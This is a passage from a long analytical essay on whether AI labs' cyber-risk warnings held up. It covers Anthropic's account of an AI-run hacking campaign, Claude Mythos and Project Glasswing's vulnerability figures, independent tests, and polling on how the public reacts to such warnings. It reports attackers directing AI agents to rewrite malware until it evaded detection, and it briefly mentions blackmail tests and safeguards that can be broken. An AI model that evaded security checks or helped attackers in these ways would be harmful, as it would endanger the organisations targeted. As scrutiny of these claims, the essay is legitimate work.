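Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This helped those firms, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's account. Klein also described a smaller role for the AI than the announcement had. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, he said that people built the program that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

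The figure of 80% to 90% covers the attacks but not this preparation. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of work, of which Claude does 85, and programmers have already spent 300 hours building the program. Claude has done 85% of the attack but only about 21% of the whole project. But the hackers can reuse the program, so after ten such attacks Claude's share of all the work is about 65%, and it rises with each further attack. Klein said the hackers could "scale themselves fairly dramatically", which describes the danger better than the percentage does.

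Some of the published figures were also too high. Anthropic first wrote in its summary post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, and corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". CyberScoop opened its article by saying that the group had reportedly breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said that the group tried to breach about 30 and got into a few.

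### What came to light afterwards

Anthropic's next major account of misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), was more useful. Published in September, it reports that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. One was a Russian-speaking spy whose targets included Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the spy's malware and rewrote it until it went undetected. In another case, criminals used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Two Chinese undergraduates ran a system that found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026).

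This time Anthropic included indicators of compromise. In July, Microsoft had also published an account of one method the Russian-speaking spy used, which involved hotel Wi-Fi, so the evidence for that case doesn't come only from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) had also studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse and concluded that dangerous attackers now stand out more for their skill in directing AI agents than for their technical skill.

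The 2025 campaign still has little independent confirmation. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, lists it and attributes it to a group probably linked to China. But the entry describes the campaign much as Anthropic did, so it adds little independent evidence. The general warning that attackers would soon work this way has held up much better than the details of the first case.

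### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company thought that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It expected other models to catch up before long, and warned that the consequences for economies and national security "could be severe".

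Under Project Glasswing, the restricted release, Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix security flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

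The evidence published that day consisted mostly of examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer. The makers of all three programs had already fixed the flaws.

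Anthropic kept most of the other flaws secret, which is normal. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details only after allowing time for a fix, usually about 90 days. Anthropic did publish a digital fingerprint of each description it withheld. Once a description is released, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had written it by the time the fingerprint was published, though a match doesn't prove that the flaw is real.

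In April, outsiders had a few impressive examples and a very large number to go on. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* complained that the cyber section of the system card neither counted the flaws nor listed them. The researcher Patrick Garrity searched the public catalogue of known flaws and found only one entry he could tie directly to Glasswing, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing CVE count is still guesswork*. That was about what anyone should have expected with most of the 90 days remaining.

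Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rested on only 198 manual reviews. The sample's size matters less than how Anthropic chose it. If the company picked the 198 reports at random and 90% were right, the true figure for all the reports would probably lie between 86% and 94%. If it picked the most promising ones, the true figure could be much lower.

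### One hundred real flaws

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, complained that Anthropic had not published Mythos's false-positive rates. A false positive is a reported flaw that is not real.

Her complaint matters because a count of real flaws doesn't show how useful a tool is. Two tools could each find 100 real flaws in a bank's software, one by making 110 reports and the other by making 10,000. About 91% of the first tool's reports would be right, compared with 1% of the second's, yet both companies could truthfully advertise 100 flaws. If each report took an hour to check, one person working full time could check the first tool's reports in under three weeks but would need about five years for the second's.

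Attackers also have to test the reports before using them, so the false-positive rate affects how dangerous the tool is as well as how much a bank should pay for it.

By May, outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos rated as high or critical in severity. Anthropic reported that month that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% deserved the high rating. Mythos was therefore much closer to the first tool than to the second, at least for the checked flaws.

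### Cheaper models and a selected piece of code

Shortly after the April announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, which sells a competing security system, tested whether small, cheap models could do what Mythos had done. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that the models "recovered much of the same analysis" when his team gave them the code that contained the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

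But recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is far easier than finding it in a whole program, because whoever selected the code has already done most of the searching. The model must also avoid reporting flaws in code that has none.

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about Fort's test, noticed that the models flagged the flawed code 18 times out of 18 but also wrongly flagged sound code 12 times out of 18. Suppose a program consists of 10,000 pieces of code, five of which contain a flaw. At these rates, a tool would find all five flaws but raise about 6,660 false alarms, so fewer than one in a thousand of its reports would be correct.

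The forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* describes a harder test by the code-scanning company Semgrep. Semgrep gave several models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing two of the showcased flaws and asked them to look for problems. None found either flaw, and they still mostly failed when the researchers pointed them to the right part of the file.

Fort accepted that his first test had given the models the relevant code. His *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that used cheap models to search the core code of two whole operating systems and detected Anthropic's best-known find. *System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar, 2026) puts the cost at less than $100. When clearbluejar tried the scanner on about 50 files with two freely downloadable models, both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made that result less clear.

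The follow-up is much better evidence than the first test, but Fort's team still knew what it hoped to find. New flaws allow a fairer comparison. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* (Fort, 2026) counts three that AISLE found in the operating system FreeBSD and three that an Anthropic researcher found there with Claude, all published in April. That is only one program in one month, and AISLE chose the comparison, but it suggests that a good system built around ordinary models could compete with Mythos at finding flaws.

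None of these tests covered the ability that worried Anthropic most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company was particularly concerned that Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks and link them from start to finish. Finding a flaw takes less skill than exploiting it and carrying the attack through to its goal. Anthropic could have made this distinction clearer in April, when its headline number was a count of flaws.

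### Schneier's assessment and Altman's charge

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also says there is "something fishy" about the data, since almost nobody had fixed the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details.

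According to the summary of Schneier's essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the model's power is comparable to that of other systems but still frightening. If he is right, AI hacking ability is already widespread, which makes the warning about it more urgent and the restricted release less useful.

Newport goes further in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, suggesting that Mythos may be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a few tests. He also suggests that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims.

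Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman told a podcast in April that it was "clearly incredible marketing" for Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos while warning about it. He compared this to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

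The joke gets the direction of the payment wrong, because Anthropic had promised its partners $100 million in free use. A critic could reply that free samples are also marketing, and that partners who come to depend on Mythos will pay for it later.

OpenAI also restricts access to some hacking abilities. It withheld GPT-2 in 2019, and by summer 2026 it was running Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for security work much like Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In June it announced Project Daybreak, in which partners use its models to find and fix flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, mentions both programs. Anthropic kept a whole model from the public, whereas Trusted Access seems to vary the safeguards on a model that others can also use. But if limiting a dangerous ability to approved users is fear-based marketing,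 Altman's company does some of it too.

### Outside tests

The best independent evidence on Mythos comes from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", which were already improving fast. Mythos continued the existing trend on security puzzles and improved more on simulated attacks that require many steps in the right order.

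According to Patrowl, a security company, Mythos solved 73% of a set of expert-level puzzles and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in three out of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, but many real networks are poorly defended.

Newport's guess that Mythos was a tuned version of Opus is hard to reconcile with AISI's results. Schneier's claim holds up better, partly because he was writing in June. By late May AISI had found that both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws* (2026). So Mythos had a real lead in April, but it shrank within weeks, as Anthropic had predicted.

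### What software makers found

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. Anthropic says this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These are strong results from companies that know their own code, but they come from Anthropic's progress report, and a company will naturally pick good examples for such a report.

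After more than 500 hours of testing, the security firm Tenable concluded in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the model made a good security team better but could not replace one.

In the spring, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received reports of five flaws from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects, and by November curl had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, where Garrity works, sells information about software flaws.

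If the other 15 reports were sound, 44% were right, far below Anthropic's advertised rate but far above what curl was used to. Patrowl says the project had earlier stopped paying for reports after the share of valid ones fell below 5%. Anthropic claims in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that AI reports to maintainers have gone from mostly rubbish to high quality. For curl, it would be more accurate to say that the reports contain much less rubbish than before.

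### Reading the public ledger

Since May Anthropic has published running totals for the open-source flaws that its models find. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November ones from Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026):

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
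| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The 94.2% can include flaws that somebody else had already reported or that the maintainer sees no need to fix, because Anthropic still counts these as real. VulnCheck found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings in the records. If all of these came from the confirmed group, the share that was both real and new would fall to about 62%. Even in this worst case, the share would be much higher than for most bug reports.

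The same rate may not apply to the 31,590 possible flaws that the outside firms had not checked, because Anthropic told the firms to start with the most serious ones, which may be easier or harder to confirm than the rest. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without this outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

Claude also tends to exaggerate how serious the flaws it finds are. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. This weakens Anthropic's April claim about thousands of serious flaws but doesn't overturn it. By May, Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it considered serious. If 90.6% of these were real and maintainers downgraded the real ones at the rate Garrity found, about 3,100 serious flaws would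 remain, not counting those that partners found in their own products.

The number of fixes has caused the most argument. VulnCheck says that Anthropic's ledger listed only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported this as the project's result after seven months. The comparison is unfair because maintainers had received only 5,087 reports, and they can't fix flaws they haven't been told about.

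The count of 217 fixes is also probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard gives 629, and Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the detailed ledger 202. Over the next two months the dashboard gained 208 fixes and the ledger 15, which suggests that Anthropic is slow to update the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the dispute, adds that the ledger covers only open-source software that Anthropic reports on, so it omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the 217 that critics credit to the whole project.

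Still, 629 fixes for 5,087 reports is only 12%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. AI can't yet do the repairs reliably either. Mierczuk and colleagues, who work at the password company 1Password, asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to fix six serious flaws. The models rarely succeeded completely, and often blocked one route of attack but left another open. Anthropic was right that defenders could use Mythos to find flaws. It was slower to see that fixing them would be harder than finding them, though it said so plainly by May.

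### More flaws, and how many attacks?

Companies and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck mainly credits AI for the increase. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed that many in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company also credits language models. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's catalogue entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

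A recorded flaw was usually in the software all along, so a higher total doesn't mean that software got worse. Attacks matter more. The share of recorded flaws that attackers are known to have used has stayed near 1.4%. If that share held steady while the total more than doubled to 100,000, attackers used about 1,400 flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. These counts don't measure the damage, since one flaw may affect a single company or a million.

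Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws attributed to Anthropic, by VulnCheck's count. Perhaps defenders fixed the others in time, or few were worth exploiting. Anthropic's September report on misuse found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its sister model Fable. The attackers Anthropic caught were using its ordinary Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The same report argued that attackers gain more from using AI to speed up every stage of an attack than from having it develop new exploits. In April, Anthropic had emphasized new exploits much more.

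### Claim by claim

| Anthropic's claim | How it stands in December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the 2025 campaign | Still unknown | Only Anthropic has published evidence, and the figure leaves out the preparation |
| Other attackers would soon work the same way | Borne out | The September 2026 cases, one of which Microsoft partly confirmed |
| Mythos found thousands of real flaws | Borne out | Outside firms confirmed 6,009 finds by Claude models, though some were duplicates |
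| Thousands of them were serious | Probably true, but Claude overstated many ratings | Maintainers agreed with barely more than half of its high ratings |
| Mythos was well ahead of other models | Borne out for carrying out attacks, overstated for finding flaws | AISI's simulated attacks; AISLE's finds in FreeBSD |
| Other models would soon catch up | Borne out | GPT-5.5's results in AISI's tests |
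| The consequences could be severe | Still unknown | More flaws in use, but no good measure of the damage |

The last claim is the hardest to judge because Anthropic acted on it. If nobody has used Mythos for a serious attack, the reason may be that Anthropic restricted the model, or that it was never as dangerous as the company feared. Anthropic's system card for the successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, describes their cyber safeguards as extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible", so the safeguards may also help explain any absence of serious attacks.

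Freely downloadable models will be a better test of the warnings, because nobody can restrict them after release and skilled users can remove their safeguards. If such models become as good at hacking as Mythos and losses from cybercrime hardly change over the following year, Anthropic will have overstated the danger. If losses jump, the months that Glasswing's partners had for fixing their software will look very valuable.

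## What do the warnings do to public opinion?

Even an accurate warning can do harm through its effect on the people who hear it. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna complain that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Gavin Baker accuses Amodei of turning the public against AI, and members of Congress have complained about panic. A long-standing fear is that people who hear too many warnings will stop listening.

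### Five headlines about extinction

The best evidence on distraction comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. The paper reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most American and the rest British.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about harms that AI causes already or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how much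 they would matter. The extinction headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
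| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of present harms | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of tests. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would look significant by chance.

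Most ratings for present harms rose slightly, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception is the result from May, when people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. Critics such as Bender would predict this, but a larger experiment a month later did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

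These effects are small, and they come from a single sitting with five news headlines rather than statements by a lab. Someone who has read about extinction every week for three years may react differently. Still, the experiments give no good reason to think that ordinary readers who worry about extinction stop worrying about biased hiring software.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

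Critics of the labs usually mean more than this when they talk about distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) presents their complaint as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that talk with these effects distracts from present harms. Together the premises imply that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, so anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

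Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry about AI. They also accept that executives are prominent in policy debates, but reply that executives dominate such debates in many industries and have usually played down the risks, as tobacco and energy companies did.

Their evidence about what companies discuss is weaker. They note that in 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a public scandal had forced him to talk about a present harm, so the example shows little about which risks companies raise by choice.

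On legislation, they cite California's governor, who signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill most concerned with catastrophe. That was a good answer in 2024, but California has since passed SB 53, and Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which deals with the most capable models and would override many state AI laws. If some of those state laws protect people from present harms, a law about catastrophe could override those protections, which would be worse than distracting from the harms.

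The remaining premise is that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, citing a 2023 analysis by Grunewald that found interest in AI ethics and funding for groups working on it had held steady or grown. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since work such as removing racial bias from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

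The paper concludes that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported". That seems right about the evidence critics have offered, but the warnings could still be a distraction. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

### Front pages, budgets and hearing days

People can worry about more than one danger at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space. If a story about a resignation from Anthropic displaces an investigation of benefits software, readers don't get the chance to worry about the software. A foundation with $10 million for AI projects and a Senate committee with 30 hearing days a year also have to choose which dangers to address.

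An experiment on individuals can't detect this, because the researchers decide what every participant reads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

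Groups that work on present harms can lose out even when their funding grows. A charity that works on algorithmic bias might see its income rise from $10 million to $12 million when it would have received $15 million without competition from groups that work on extinction. Researchers could look for such losses by counting hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after a prominent warning, and September 2026 would be a good month to study.

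### What Americans told pollsters

Baker's complaint is about dislike of AI rather than distraction, and polls show that the dislike is real. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center findings on how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a survey on whether AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers harm and good in people's own day-to-day lives. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a poll conducted with the Washington Post and Ipsos.

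| Poll | Answer | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 50% (2025) | 52% (June) |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | Bad for society | | 57% (October) |

Poll results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that, which probably explains why its figure for harm is so much lower than Quinnipiac's. Questions about extinction vary even more. In the October poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. A year earlier, 53% had told Yahoo News and YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Because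 the two polls asked different questions, the 20-point gap doesn't show that fear declined.

### Before and after the warnings

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. The extinction statement came out in that period, but so did GPT-4, and tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The poll cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the products. Since then the labs have warned more often and more loudly, yet Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, and Gallup's fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025.

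Quinnipiac asked people in both March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good, which is the closest thing to a test of the warnings' effect. Between those polls, Anthropic announced Mythos, Coxon resigned and Hubinger said that AI could kill everyone. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. Sampling error could hide a small rise, but probably not one of more than about three points.

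Most of the increase had already happened. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that the figure had risen 11 points in a year. An NBC News poll from around the start of March found that 57% of voters thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). The labs' warnings may have contributed, since Anthropic published its blackmail tests, its report on Chinese hackers and Amodei's long essay during that year. But if those caused an 11-point rise, it is odd that the much more widely reported warnings of September caused no rise.

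One poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), suggests the opposite. It ran from 18 to 21 September, less than two weeks after Coxon's resignation. The results may still be compatible. In the headline experiments, reading about extinction made people worry more about extinction but had little consistent effect on anything else. The September warnings could likewise have made Americans more afraid of what future AI might do without changing their opinion of how AI affects their daily lives.

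### Jobs, electricity bills and privacy

Americans have many other reasons to dislike AI. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Far fewer saw a high risk of extinction. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 63% of voters told Fox News that AI hurts privacy and 13% that it helps.

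The differences by age support the idea that worry about jobs is a cause. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the biggest increase of any age group. The share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% over the same year. People at the start of their careers have the most to fear from software that does junior work. Amodei's 2025 prediction about entry-level office jobs may have frightened them more than anything he said about extinction, so Baker may be partly right about Amodei, but because of his warning about jobs.

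People object to data centres for more local reasons, which don't depend on believing that AI will kill anyone. Quinnipiac found in March that 65% of Americans would oppose one in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports the reasons, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use.

These explanations have a weakness too. In the Fox News poll reported in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, only 5% of voters mentioned jobs and 1% data centres when asked to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. People may agree that a danger is serious when a pollster names it, even if they hadn't thought about it much before. The share who called AI frightening or dangerous was 10%, down from 16% in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the labs have been terrifying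 the public.

### Who gives the warning

Amodei blames AI's unpopularity on a "crisis of trust", and polls show that trust is low. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot.

Distrust of AI companies doesn't show what people think of the companies' warnings. CBS News (2026) came closer in May, when it asked adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. In that poll, 78% said the companies were trying to give themselves more power, the same share said they were trying to replace human workers, and 71% said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Many people evidently think the companies have both good and bad motives, and someone who thinks Anthropic wants power may still believe its warnings are sincere.

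In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an argument about the powers of prosecutors and attributed it to a convicted criminal. The criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power than when he argued for giving them less, because he seemed to be arguing against his own interest. A lab that warns about its own product should be more persuasive for the same reason, but only to people who think the warning is against the lab's interest, and those who see it as advertising will discount it.

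Independent scientists have less to gain from a warning than AI companies do. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops, scientific organisations and government regulators took the top three places, ahead of the companies in fourth. But the question was about who should be in charge rather than whose warnings people believe, and the institute is itself a campaigner. Researchers could measure how much the speaker matters by showing people the same warning attributed to a lab, to a university scientist or to no one.

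Politicians also affect public opinion. President Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". In the October poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Some Republicans may be following Trump, though others may already have been sceptical.

### Fear with something to do

Health researchers have spent decades studying fear appeals, messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* explains one of the most widely used theories, in which a frightened person can try to control either the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, or the fear, by resisting the message. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes earlier experiments, from 1953, in which people resisted in these ways: they stopped paying attention, turned against the speaker, or forgot the threat and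 played it down.

The largest summary of this research, *Appealing to Fear* (2015) by the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages modestly shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction. The effect was about twice as large when the messages included advice on what people could do, and it was larger for one-time actions than for habits. The researchers found no conditions in which the messages backfired.

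*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over this, in which opponents argue that fear makes people defensive and works only in rare cases. Much of the evidence also doesn't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study checked whether people got the vaccine. In that study, of tetanus vaccination, the frightening version made no difference.

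"Install this update today" is close to an ideal fear appeal because it names one action that takes a few minutes and fixes the specific flaw. *When information security depends on font size* found that prominent, threatening computer-security warnings produced slightly more fear and a slightly stronger intention to act than discreet, mild ones.

"AI could kill everyone" describes the worst possible threat and gives nearly all its readers nothing useful to do. The theory predicts that they will manage their fear instead. SmarterArticles describes a similar reaction in an imagined scene where people read Hubinger's warning, mention it to whoever is in the room, and within the hour ask a chatbot to draft an email.

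The comparison has limits, because most fear-appeal studies concern private decisions such as whether to smoke, and extinction is a matter for governments. Fear has not stopped Americans from forming opinions about what governments should do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% hold that view, and that about eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed development. However, these polls don't measure whether people act on their opinions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking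 about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group.

### When the tornado doesn't come

Software updates pose their own problem because they arrive so often. Weather forecasters have studied the danger of repeated alarms especially closely because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%, which suggests that some people had learned to ignore the warnings. But in 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Liu and Michael Egnoto found, using surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, that the false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict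 whether they took shelter. Most residents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The surveys relied on what people said they did, so the death figures may be better evidence, though they don't directly show why people failed to take cover.

People may respond better to warnings that include the odds. In a 2015 experiment, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a computer's advice, which was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

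These findings apply best to cyber warnings, because a claim that AI may kill everyone within ten years can't become a false alarm until the ten years are up, though people may lose interest sooner. So far there is little sign that the public has stopped listening. Seven years after OpenAI's largely mistaken warning about GPT-2, Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

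### Warnings that prevent the disaster

Tornado warnings are unusually easy to check for accuracy, because taking shelter doesn't stop the tornado. Many other warnings prompt precautions that prevent the disaster, and the better those precautions work, the more often accurate warnings can look false. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings, 30 of which concern real dangers, and precautions prevent 27 of the disasters. The public sees three disasters and may conclude that 97 of the warnings were false, when only 70 were.

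The millennium bug is the best-known example. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings had been a racket. Sceptics had a reasonable argument, since some countries that prepared much less also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries used software that foreign companies had already repaired.

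Anthropic may face the same dispute over Mythos if no large wave of attacks comes. The repairs made under Project Glasswing are better evidence than a year without such a wave, because they show that the flaws existed, even if nobody can know whether criminals would have found them.

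## How a company can warn so that others can check and act

The repairs under Project Glasswing count as evidence because people outside Anthropic checked the flaws and fixed them. A company that wants people to believe a warning can plan for such checks before it publishes. It also has to tell people what to do, so that they can act on the warning. Doing both takes time and money, and often makes the announcement less exciting.

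### Showing the measurements

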